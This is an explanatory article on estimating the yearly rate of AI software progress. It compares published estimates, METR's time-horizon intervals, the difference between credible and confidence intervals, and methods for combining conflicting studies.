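# How to state a best guess and an 80% credible interval for the rate of AI software progress

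## What does "10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×" claim?

AI software progress is the yearly factor by which better algorithms and data reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Researchers often call it algorithmic progress. They measure this computing power, or training compute, in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Suppose one developer needs 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model to some level of ability, and a year later another developer reaches the same level with 10²⁴ FLOP. Software progress over that year was 10×, because the same ability took a tenth of the compute. Better chips don't count as software progress because they make each operation cheaper without reducing the number of operations needed.

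Many forecasts about AI use the rate of AI software progress as an input, including forecasts of when AI will match human abilities and of how fast AI would improve once it did its own research. Nobody can observe this rate directly. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, reviewed the published studies, whose error bars ran from about 1.1× to 300× a year. His own best guess was around 10× a year, with an 80% credible interval of 2× to 50×, though he added that these numbers might change from day to day.

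Ho's figure covers all training compute. This includes post-training, when developers take a model already trained on a large amount of text and teach it to follow instructions or reason at length. He prefers "software progress" to "algorithmic progress" because he suspects better data accounts for most of the gain.

A 10× gain can mean that the same ability takes a tenth of the compute, or that the same compute produces an ability that used to take ten times as much. The two usually go together, but not always. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. This reduces the compute needed to match the larger model but does little to help anyone surpass it. Catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that some model has already reached, can therefore be faster than progress at the frontier.

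### Three numbers on a log scale

A best guess usually means a median, so the forecaster thinks the true rate is as likely to be above 10× as below it. The ends of an 80% interval are normally the 10th and 90th percentiles, which here means a 10% chance that the rate is below 2× and a 10% chance that it is above 50×. That leaves a 40% chance that the rate is between 2× and 10×, and a 40% chance that it is between 10× and 50×. Ho did not say whether he was using either convention, and an 80% interval could instead leave 5% below and 15% above.

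Those two middle pieces span the same ratio, since 10 is five times 2 and 50 is five times 10. Ratios matter here because rates of this kind multiply. Two years at 2× make 4×, two years at 10× make 100×, and two years at 50× make 2,500×. On an ordinary scale, 10 is 8 units from 2 and 40 units from 50, but on a log scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, 2× and 50× are equally far from 10×. Ho's statement thus amounts to "10×, give or take a factor of five, with 80% probability". No plus-or-minus figure could express this, since 10 plus or minus 40 would include negative rates, which have no meaning here.

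Some people find halving times easier to picture. At a yearly factor of r, the compute needed for a fixed ability halves every 12 × (log 2 / log r) months.

| Yearly factor | Chance that the true rate is lower | Halving time | Compute to match a 10²⁵ FLOP model a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10% | 12 months | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10× | 50% | 3.6 months | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 50× | 90% | about 2.1 months | 2 × 10²³ FLOP |

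The range is wide, but it still conflicts with some views. Someone who thinks that software has nearly stopped improving, and that developers owe their recent gains to larger budgets, disagrees with Ho, because his numbers imply only a 10% chance that the halving time exceeds a year.

### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

Ho called his range a credible interval. An 80% credible interval is a range that the forecaster believes has an 80% chance of containing the true value. Most ranges in research papers are confidence intervals, where the percentage describes the procedure used to produce the range. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) takes its definition from Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who introduced the idea in the 1930s. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over repeated samples, would produce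 ranges containing the true value 95% of the time. Neyman asked whether, once the sample is in hand, the true value has that probability of lying between the two limits, and wrote that the answer "is obviously in the negative".

Morey and colleagues illustrate this distinction with an example from the older literature. A submersible ten metres long has lost contact with its support ship, and rescuers need to locate its hatch, which is exactly halfway along the hull. Two bubbles rise to the surface, each from a random point along the hull. One simple procedure is to use the stretch between the bubbles as the interval. Each bubble is as likely to come from the front half of the hull as from the back half, so the hatch lies between them half the time, which makes the stretch a valid 50% confidence interval.

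If the bubbles surface at the 4-metre and 6-metre marks, the hatch must lie within 5 metres of both, so it is between 1 and 9. If every spot in that stretch is equally likely, the chance that the hatch lies between the bubbles is 2 metres out of 8, or 25%. If the bubbles had surfaced at 1 and 7 instead, they would be too far apart to have come from the same half of the hull, so the hatch would certainly lie between them. The procedure that produced both intervals succeeds half the time overall, but a rescuer who has seen where the bubbles are should not put 50% on either interval.

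Getting from the bubbles to "25%" required the extra assumption that every position of the hatch was equally likely before the bubbles appeared. Statisticians call such an assumption a prior distribution. According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a credible interval needs everything that the confidence interval assumes, and a prior as well. With plenty of data and little prior knowledge, the two kinds of interval often nearly coincide, so confusing them does little harm. For software progress, however, data are scarce and forecasters do know something beforehand. When one way of fitting the data gave a rate of 30,000× a year, for example, Ho judged that rate implausible and set it aside as a dubious outlier.

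Even people with training often mistake confidence intervals for probability ranges. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) found this mistake to be common when they reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*. For *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues surveyed 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology. On average, the researchers endorsed more than three of six statements that the survey counted as false, according to a later summary by Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018). The exact score is open to dispute because Miller and Ulrich argued that some of the six statements could be correct.

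Ho's list of published estimates includes a 2025 study by him and his colleagues, which had a main estimate of 6× a year and 95% confidence intervals running from 2× to 50× across different families of models. A few months later, he gave the same range as his personal 80% interval. A reader who mistook the study's 95% for a probability would leave a 5% chance that the rate was outside the range, while Ho left 20%. He had reason to leave more, because a study's error bars hold only if its statistical model is right. The model in one of his papers treated all laboratories as having equally good software at any given time, which he calls clearly false. Doubt about whether a study's model, data or definition is right is called structural uncertainty.

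### METR's error bar and METR's belief

In December 2025 METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, published a confidence interval and its own, different, belief about the same number, which organisations rarely do. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them. It then has each model attempt the same tasks several times, fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time grows, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A time horizon of two hours therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the model may finish them in minutes.

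METR reported a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the same announcement, METR said it did not think the high upper end reflected what the model could do, and that it would be surprised if further investigation showed a time horizon above 20 hours.

The upper end came from how METR builds its intervals, which METR (2026) describes in a technical note. A program randomly resamples the existing tasks, so that some appear twice and others drop out, and fits the curve again. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. But only 14 of the 170 tasks in use at the time would take a person eight hours or more. In a draw where Opus 4.5 happened to do well on the few long tasks, little pulled the curve down, so it crossed 50% at very long task lengths, where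 METR had almost no data. METR's staff had also worked with the model, watched it on tasks outside the set and seen its scores on other tests, but the calculation used none of that knowledge.

METR said that the upper end was too high to reflect the model's abilities and blamed the shortage of long tasks, so an interval that expressed its belief would have stopped lower. The word "surprised" doesn't show this by itself, because METR attached no number to it. Even someone who read the interval as a belief would put only a 2.5% probability on a value above the upper end, and would be surprised by one.

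Other considerations, however, would make a belief wider than the error bar. METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact. For many tasks that time is an expert's guess, and by the technical note's estimate only 80% of such guesses come within a factor of four of the truth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty about human times in the calculation and found that the intervals widened by 14%. Systematic error in the human times is a larger worry. An error as big as the usual difference in speed between two people would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

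The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses the data to determine that shape, which gave better predictions on held-back tasks. For some older models, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. By contrast, when METR tried alternative curves on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates mostly stayed inside the existing interval, which was already very wide. On the middle of the range, one of the original METR paper's main authors wrote that they had "no idea" whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

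Weeks later, in January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. The new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The model had not changed, but the upper end of the interval had dropped by about eight hours, in the direction METR expected. This is good evidence for METR's judgment but not proof, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and a different mix of tasks slightly changes what is being measured.

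### What a probability about an unobservable rate means

METR could at least add tasks and measure again, but no one will ever directly measure the true rate of software progress. It is therefore reasonable to ask what Ho's 80% adds to "I'm not sure".

In the classic answer, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti worked out in the 1920s and 1930s, a probability determines which bets a person regards as fair. If Ho believes his 80%, he should think it fair to win $20 if the true rate lies between 2× and 50× and lose $80 if it does not, and he should be equally willing to take the other side. He should also accept even money on whether the rate exceeds 10×, and risk $90 to win $10 on a bet that it exceeds 2×. Bets like these can reveal that people do not believe the probabilities they state. For example, a 2.5% chance corresponds to odds of 39 to 1 against. If METR's staff would gladly have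 offered longer odds than that against a time horizon above 20 hours 25 minutes, their actual probability was below 2.5%.

Real bets, though, have to be settled by something both parties can observe. A single pair of models is not enough. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute, which implies a rate of 5¹², or roughly 244 million×, a year. Ho mentions this case as an absurdity. A comparison over a longer period is more informative. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020 and did far better on a test of general knowledge. Ho derives a rate of 2× to 5× a year from this comparison, which falls in the lower half of his interval. Someone who believed in 50× would have to explain cases like this.

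A careful new study would be a better test, and the interval implies a forecast of what such a study will find. The forecast has to be wider than the interval because the study will have errors of its own. Suppose a forecaster shares Ho's view and expects an unbiased study to land within a factor of three of the true rate 80% of the time. If both uncertainties are independent and log-normal (bell-shaped on a log scale), their combined 80% range extends √((ln 5)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 1.95 on either side of the best guess in log units, which is a factor of about seven. The forecaster should give an 80% probability to a result between roughly 1.4× and 70×, and about one chance in forty to a result above 200×. If the study did report 200×, the forecaster would have to revise the estimate or find fault with the study.

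Even a forecast about a published number can become hard to score reliably. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and most of Cotra's probability lay above 16 hours.

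Checking a single interval against the true value can't show that 80% was the right probability to attach. But people who give one such interval usually give many, and some of those concern quantities that can be looked up later. If about 80% of a person's 80% intervals contain the truth, that person is well calibrated, and readers have some reason to trust the next interval, even on a question that will never resolve. Calibration is a frequency, like the coverage of Neyman's confidence intervals, but it is counted over one person's judgments about different things rather than over imaginary repetitions of one study.

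The record's value depends on which judgments it includes. A good record on elections would be little reason to trust Ho's interval for software progress, because he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and researchers still disagree about what they are measuring. Estimates made from thin data are more relevant when others later measured the same quantities better, as happened with the time horizon of Opus 4.5.

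## Why do measurements of software progress disagree so much?

Central estimates of software progress run from about 2× to about 60× a year. Part of this spread is real disagreement between researchers who study the same quantity with different models or data. The rest arises because researchers use one name for several quantities, so their estimates can differ and still all be right.

The most familiar estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools their result with three others, gives it as a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. The *International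 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2× to 6×, from a 2024 study. But when Ho listed the published estimates for Epoch AI, he recalculated the interval for his 2024 study on updated data and got 1.5× to 64×, with the same central estimate but an upper end ten times higher.

Later studies changed the measure of ability, the method or both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of ability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used METR's time horizons instead. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) tracked the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*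 (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separated progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies.

Hans Gundlach led two further studies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) got their evidence by training small models with and without particular innovations. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and Thompson tracked the price of using a model rather than the compute needed to train one.

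| Source | Models from | What it measures | Method | Central estimate per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute for a fixed performance | Statistical model | 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%); later 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, main result | 2023–2025 | Training compute for a fixed ability, at the frontier | Statistical model, slope from model families | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
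| The same, one slope for all models | 2023–2025 | The same | Statistical model | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× (95%) |
| The same, least squares | 2023–2025 | Training compute for a fixed ability | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| The same, direct observation | 2023–2025 | Catch-up progress | Lines through cheapest models | 10× | 2× to 400× across ability levels |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Training compute for a fixed time horizon | Statistical model | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× (95%) |
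| Scher, for MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catch-up progress | Lines through cheapest models | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted mean) | 2× to 30,000× across ability levels |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Progress shared by all developers | Regression with company effects | About 3.5× | None given |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Gains from known pre-training innovations | Experiments and extrapolation | 2.1× | None given |
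| *The Price of Progress* | Up to 2025 | Price of using open models at a fixed score, less hardware gains | Price trend | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× (90%) |

### Lines through the cheapest models

In the more direct of the two main methods, a researcher picks a level of ability and lists, in order of release, the models that reach it. The researcher keeps the first model and each later one that used less training compute than every model before it. The researcher then plots the compute of these models on a log scale against release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the factor by which the minimum compute fell each year. Repeating this at other levels of ability gives more slopes, which the researcher must combine.

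Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI and his measure of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose index averages ten benchmarks. He drew a trend line for every fifth point on the index. The minimum compute fell by about 30,000× a year among models scoring at least 45, but by 2× a year among those scoring at least 50. The median rate was 16× a year. When he weighted the levels by how much he trusted each, the average (on a log scale) was 57×, which is the "60×" in his title.

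Much of the gap between 16× and 57× comes from the level at 45. Without it, and with Scher's other weights unchanged, the average falls to about 25×. The first model to reach that level, xAI's Grok 3, used a very large amount of compute. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, though Scher acknowledged that software had not improved by an order of magnitude in that week.

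The method also tends to select models with underestimated compute, because it keeps only the model that used the least compute at each point. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200×, until he found errors in the compute figures for a couple of models. Missing data also affected the slope. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher had no good compute figure for it. Starting the line with o1 would have made the slope gentler.

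To test how much his results depended on single models, Scher removed each record-setter in turn, worked out which models would then have set the records, and refitted the line. At the level of 30, the slope stayed between 14× and 26×. At 40 it ranged from 8.5× to about 17,000×, and at 45 from about 3,300× to more than 200,000×. Because most of the lower ends of these ranges remained high, Scher concluded that outliers were not the main reason for his fast rates. That is a fair reading of the lower ends, but the upper ends show that removing one model can change the answer a thousandfold at some levels.

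A commenter objected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were driving the results. The commenter argued that their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for poor software, so any line starting from one of these models would drop steeply once an ordinary competitor arrived. When Scher reran the analysis without either model, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×.

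The commenter conceded the point about the two models but still thought the method unreliable, because its results were scattered and depended on choices that should not matter. Scher agreed that the scatter was a reason to distrust the exact number, and gave an all-things-considered estimate of 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. But he pointed out that even the low results were mostly above the 3× he had believed before. The two moved closer together during the exchange. The commenter agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress, and their central forecasts for the next year implied falls of 20× and about 13×. The exchange gives good reason to believe the rate is well above 3×, but little reason to prefer an estimate of 60× to one of 15×.

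### Statistical models of ability and compute

Ho and colleagues had tried the direct method on their own data and got slopes from 2× to 400×, with a median of 10×. They trusted it less than a statistical model and put it in an appendix. Scher thought they should have trusted the direct method more, because the most important step of the statistical method relied on only 12 AI models.

That method starts from an assumption about how ability depends on compute:

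C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's ability, F is its training compute, k is how much extra compute raises ability, and b is the quality of the software. Ho and colleagues first estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained in several sizes with the same recipe, because the models in each family differed in compute but had the same software. They then used k to calculate b for every other model and see how fast it rose among the most capable ones. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

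Only three model families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly factor was exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6×. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it have large effects. Ho and colleagues got 4× using the LLaMA 2 family alone, where k was 0.20, and 20× using LLaMA 3.1, where k was 0.12. They could not explain why extra compute seemed to help so little in the LLaMA 3.1 family, and were suspicious of the result, but had no strong reason to leave it out.

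Another way to find k is to fit a single slope through every model whose compute is known. This uses far more data, but newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so the slope attributes some of software's effect to compute. The resulting rate is 2.7×. A regression that estimates the effects of compute and release date together gave 20×, but it had little information with which to separate compute from software, because both improved over the same years. The same team got central estimates of 2.7×, 6×, 10× and 20× from one dataset.

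Whitfill and colleagues applied similar reasoning to time horizons, and a rough version of their calculation shows where the uncertainty comes from. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3× a year. Within two families of models, the time horizon was roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.454. Without software progress, 3.3× growth would therefore have required about 14 times as much compute each year. Developers increased training compute about fourfold, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for software. If the power were 0.35, the same calculation would leave about 7×. Their interval therefore extends much further above the central estimate than below it, from 1.9× to 37×.

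Estimates also depend on which models a study includes. Mertens and colleagues fitted one equation to 809 models and found that shared progress was worth 7.5× between early 2023 and late 2024. The midpoints of their first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this is roughly 3.5× a year. They also fitted the equation to smaller groups, and those coefficients imply gains over the same stretch of time of 2.2× for the 122 models from major developers, about 51× for the larger half of those models, and 1.7× for the smaller half. The 2.2× and 1.7× estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero progress.

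### When some developers have better software than others

Ho assumes that every laboratory has equally good software. Parker Whitfill pointed out in 2025 that this assumption biases the result whenever software quality and compute are correlated within a year, and that the bias can make it too high or too low.

Suppose that software improves by 3× a year while the typical developer's compute grows by 4×. Suppose also that, within any year, developers with ten times the compute have software twice as good. Someone comparing models from the same year will see large models doing very well and attribute too much of their performance to compute. This leaves too little of the overall progress to attribute to software, so the estimate of software progress is only 1.7× a year. Now suppose instead that developers with ten times the compute have software half as good, perhaps because scarcity forces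 the others to be careful. The same comparison will then understate the effect of compute, and the estimate will be 8.7× a year, even though the true rate is still 3×.

In his review for Epoch AI, Ho called this criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and wrote that true growth might be as much as 9× slower than the estimate in his own paper.

The differences between developers are large enough to matter. Among smaller models, Mertens and colleagues found that some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. They also saw signs that developers of smaller models were more efficient, which would mean that simpler studies overstate progress, but this was not statistically significant. The opposite pattern is also plausible, since the companies with the most compute can hire the most researchers. Mertens and colleagues reduce the problem by estimating a separate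 effect for each major company, but this cannot remove it entirely, because efficiency also varied between models from the same developer, by a factor of 41 between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

### Gains that grow with scale

The equation C = k log F + b also assumes that better software saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small LSTMs, the standard language model design before 2017, and small Transformers, the design that replaced them. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Most of the other innovations they tested gave small gains that did not grow with scale.

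They then extrapolated to the compute that developers were using in 2023. The Transformer contributed a gain of 352×, and a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between a larger model and more data contributed another 3.7×. With smaller innovations included, the total gain since 2012 was 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year, slightly below the 2.23× in the earlier version that Ho reviewed. On a log scale, the Transformer and the 2022 correction made up 88% of the total.

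This means that a yearly rate can reflect growth in compute as well as new software. If a developer adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only bought more compute, its measured advantage over an LSTM would still grow every year. Gundlach and colleagues found that a series of ever-larger modern models improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they put the gain over the whole period at perhaps 20×, which is only 1.3× a year. A rate measured at the frontier therefore overstates both progress for small developers and how fast software would improve if compute stopped growing.

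However, the experiments were small. The largest model had 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They also left better data and post-training out of the 2.1×, so it is a low estimate of software progress as a whole. Even for pre-training, their total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for the same years.

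*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, puts the gains from core algorithms since 2018 at less than 10×, apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction. It checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 at about one six-hundredth of the cost. The post suggests that cheaper hardware might explain 6× of this, better algorithms 5×, better use of the hardware 2.5× and better data 8×. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, by a combined 40× in seven years, or 1.7× a year. The breakdown is a guess, and the writer claims no expertise, but scale dependence would predict a low rate for such a small model.

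### Better data and borrowed compute

Better data counts as software progress, so it is not a mistake for a study to include its effects. But some data takes a lot of compute to produce. When a developer distils a small model from a larger one, the usual accounting includes only the small model's compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from, at 3% of the training compute. The apparent gain of more than thirty times was possible only because the larger model had already been trained.

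Including distilled models is harmless when estimating catch-up progress. Scher argued that there was no principled reason to exclude them, because the larger models exist and other developers will learn from them. But including them biases estimates of frontier progress upwards, since developers at the frontier have no better model to learn from. The size of the bias is uncertain. When Ho and colleagues put distilled models back into their data, their main estimate fell from 6× to 5×, a small change in the opposite direction to the expected bias. Developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation, though, so some distilled models were probably in the data all along.

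Ho suspects that better data accounts for most of the gain, but the evidence Gundlach and colleagues cite on ordinary web text gives limited support for this. In one large comparison, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though the creators of a newer dataset claimed a gain of 10×. If data explains rates near 10× a year, much of the gain must come from material that developers write or generate for training.

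### Missing post-training compute

Few developers publish how much compute they spend on post-training, so most compute figures in these studies cover pre-training alone. This can make an estimate too high or too low, depending on how the study measures ability.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues considered only pre-training, so their 3× is too low as an estimate of all software progress, which includes gains from post-training. Studies based on benchmark scores give estimates that are too high, because they include the benefits of post-training but not the compute it used. Scher believed this compute was below 10% of pre-training compute for the vast majority of his models. If so, the error is small, but it grows as developers use more compute for post-training, as xAI did with Grok 4.

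Estimates for different periods can differ simply because progress was uneven. Ho's list for Epoch AI includes an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained the equivalent of 10× in training compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Averaged over two years, that gain multiplies the yearly rate of progress by 3.2, enough to turn a pre-training rate of 3× into nearly 10×. Averaged over the six years that Whitfill and colleagues studied, it multiplies the rate by only 1.5. This may partly explain why their estimate, which includes post-training, is so close to the older 3×.

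Reasoning also shifts some of the compute from training to use. To check his trend, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about an eleventh of the training compute. But it produced about 60 million tokens (fragments of words) to complete the Artificial Analysis index, against 8.5 million for the older model. Progress was very fast measured by training compute alone, but would be slower if the measure included the compute used to complete a task.

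### Training for the test

Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and questions from older benchmarks can leak into training data. Both make recent models look more capable than they are, which biases estimates of software progress upwards.

Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing recent benchmarks that leading AI companies had used in their own announcements with recent benchmarks they had not. Models scored 0.12 units of ability higher on the first set, when the frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year. The gap could easily have arisen by chance. If it was real and had built up over two years, it would have added 0.06 units a year and inflated the yearly rate by a factor of exp(0.06/0.168), or about 1.4, making a true rate of 4.2× look like 6×. The choice of k has a larger effect. The test would not detect training that raised scores on both sets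 of benchmarks without making models more useful elsewhere.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Even a study free of all these biases would have to choose whether to measure catch-up progress or progress at the frontier. Researchers can observe catch-up progress directly from released models. Measuring frontier progress requires comparing today's best model with the model that last year's software would have produced with today's compute. Researchers can't observe that second model, so they have to estimate its performance from a scaling trend, which is why k matters so much.

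Besides using distillation, later developers can copy published methods and know that the goal is achievable, so catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier. Mertens and colleagues' data show how large the difference between the two can be. The compute needed for a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among major developers in their sample, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. At the frontier over the same years, the training compute of the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, and this increase alone could account for the whole improvement in its score. The frontier result depends on outsiders' guesses about the size of secret models and leaves out reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues included the few reasoning models they had, compute explained less of the progress but was still the largest factor.

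Similar estimates can mislead as much as conflicting ones, because they may describe different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known figures that are close to each other: 3× from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 3× from *The Price of Progress*, and a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The first is for pre-training. The second is for the cost of running a model, which can fall because developers distil their best models into small ones, regardless of what the best models cost to train. Amodei's figure covers ways of running models more efficiently on the hardware, which save money without reducing the number of operations. Some of that work may only restore efficiency that a company lost when it connected more chips together. Anyone who multiplies Amodei's figure by the growth in compute could then count the same gain twice.

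Sorting the estimates by what they measure removes some of the conflict. Most of the estimates for pre-training, the frontier or progress common to all developers lie between 2× and 6×. A forecaster who wants to know how fast the best models would improve on a fixed budget should start from these. Estimates that follow the cheapest models at a fixed ability lie between 10× and 60×, and a forecaster who wants to know how soon a smaller company could reproduce today's best model should start there. Estimates within each group still disagree widely, even though they concern the same quantity. Scher's two ways of averaging the same slopes give results that differ by a factor of more than three, and the estimates that Ho and colleagues drew from their statistical models differ by a factor of seven.

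## How can conflicting studies be combined into one interval?

A forecaster who wants a single interval for software progress can't simply average the published ones. The studies have different targets, leave out different things and mostly understate their own uncertainty. The following procedure deals with these problems in turn:

1. Choose the quantity: catch-up or frontier progress, which stages of training, and which years.
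2. Convert each study's estimate and interval to a log scale.
3. Adjust each estimate for whatever the study leaves out of that quantity.
4. Widen each interval for structural uncertainty.
5. Give each study a weight.
6. Combine the studies in a way that keeps the disagreement between them.
7. Compare the answer with pairs of real models.

### From a published error bar to a usable one

Suppose the target is the yearly fall in the total training compute, including post-training, needed to reach a given capability at today's frontier. One relevant study, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), estimated 2.7× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.8× to 6.3×.

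Log points are a convenient unit for combining rates. A yearly factor of r equals ln r log points a year, so this study's estimate is 0.99 log points a year, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 1.85. Adjustments are easy in this unit because multiplying factors means adding their log points. If the errors are roughly normal on this scale, dividing the interval's width by 3.92 gives a standard error of about 0.32.

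The study covers only pre-training, so the forecaster has to add an estimate for post-training, for which there is little evidence. The gain from the first reasoning models is 1.5× a year if averaged over six years, or 3.2× a year if averaged over two. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also lists an informal figure of 3× a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. A forecaster might settle on 2× a year, with an 80% interval of 1.2× to 3.3×. This adds 0.69 log points to the estimate, with a standard error of 0.4.

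Structural uncertainty is harder to quantify, but a forecaster can gauge it roughly from how much the results vary when the same researchers analyse the same data in different ways. In their later study, Ho and colleagues got estimates of 2.7×, 6×, 10× and 20× from one dataset, and the natural logs of these estimates have a standard deviation of 0.84. This figure may be too large, because the 10× estimate measures catch-up progress, or too small, because any fault in the dataset affects all four estimates. If the forecaster accepts 0.84 and treats the three errors as independent, the total standard error is √(0.32² + 0.4² + 0.84²) ≈ 0.98.

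The estimate from this one study is now 5.4× a year, with an 80% interval of 1.5× to 19×. Converting the published error bar to 80% would have given 1.8× to 4.1×. Almost three-quarters of the new variance is structural uncertainty that the published error bar left out.

Researchers sometimes say what uncertainty their intervals leave out. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss reanalysed METR's tests using a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty. He found that the time horizon doubled every 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. But he warned that all his credible intervals were too narrow because he had treated the time each task takes a human as known. He had only an average time for each task, usually from two or three people, and lacked the raw data to model the error.

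Treating an uncertain input as known can shift the central estimate as well as narrow the interval. In a technical note, METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. To see how this noise affects time horizons, METR's statistician added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result suggested that removing the noise would lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. This is mainly because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are overestimates.

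Moss also tried four shapes for the trend, and they fitted the existing data about equally well. With steady exponential growth, his 95% interval for when the time horizon would reach 125 years ran from June 2031 to October 2033, a span of 28 months. Switching to a curve that bends upwards moved the average date 31 months earlier, to December 2029, which is a bigger change than the full width of that interval.

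### Why precision weighting gives too narrow an answer

The usual way to combine independent measurements of one quantity is to weight each by its precision, 1/s², where s is its standard error. The combined standard error is 1/√(Σ 1/s²), which is smaller than that of any single study and shrinks with each study added. This method, which medical researchers call fixed-effect meta-analysis, is correct if the results differ only by chance.

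Precision weighting can produce too narrow an interval when the estimates share data and disagree. Two fits by Ho and colleagues to the same data gave 2.7× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.1× to 6.5×, and 20× a year, with an interval of 7× to 40×. Precision weighting combines them into an estimate of 7.5×, with a 95% interval of 4× to 14×. On a log scale, this interval is narrower than either of the originals, even though the second fit added no data and the original intervals don't overlap. The combined estimate is also outside the first interval and only just inside the second.

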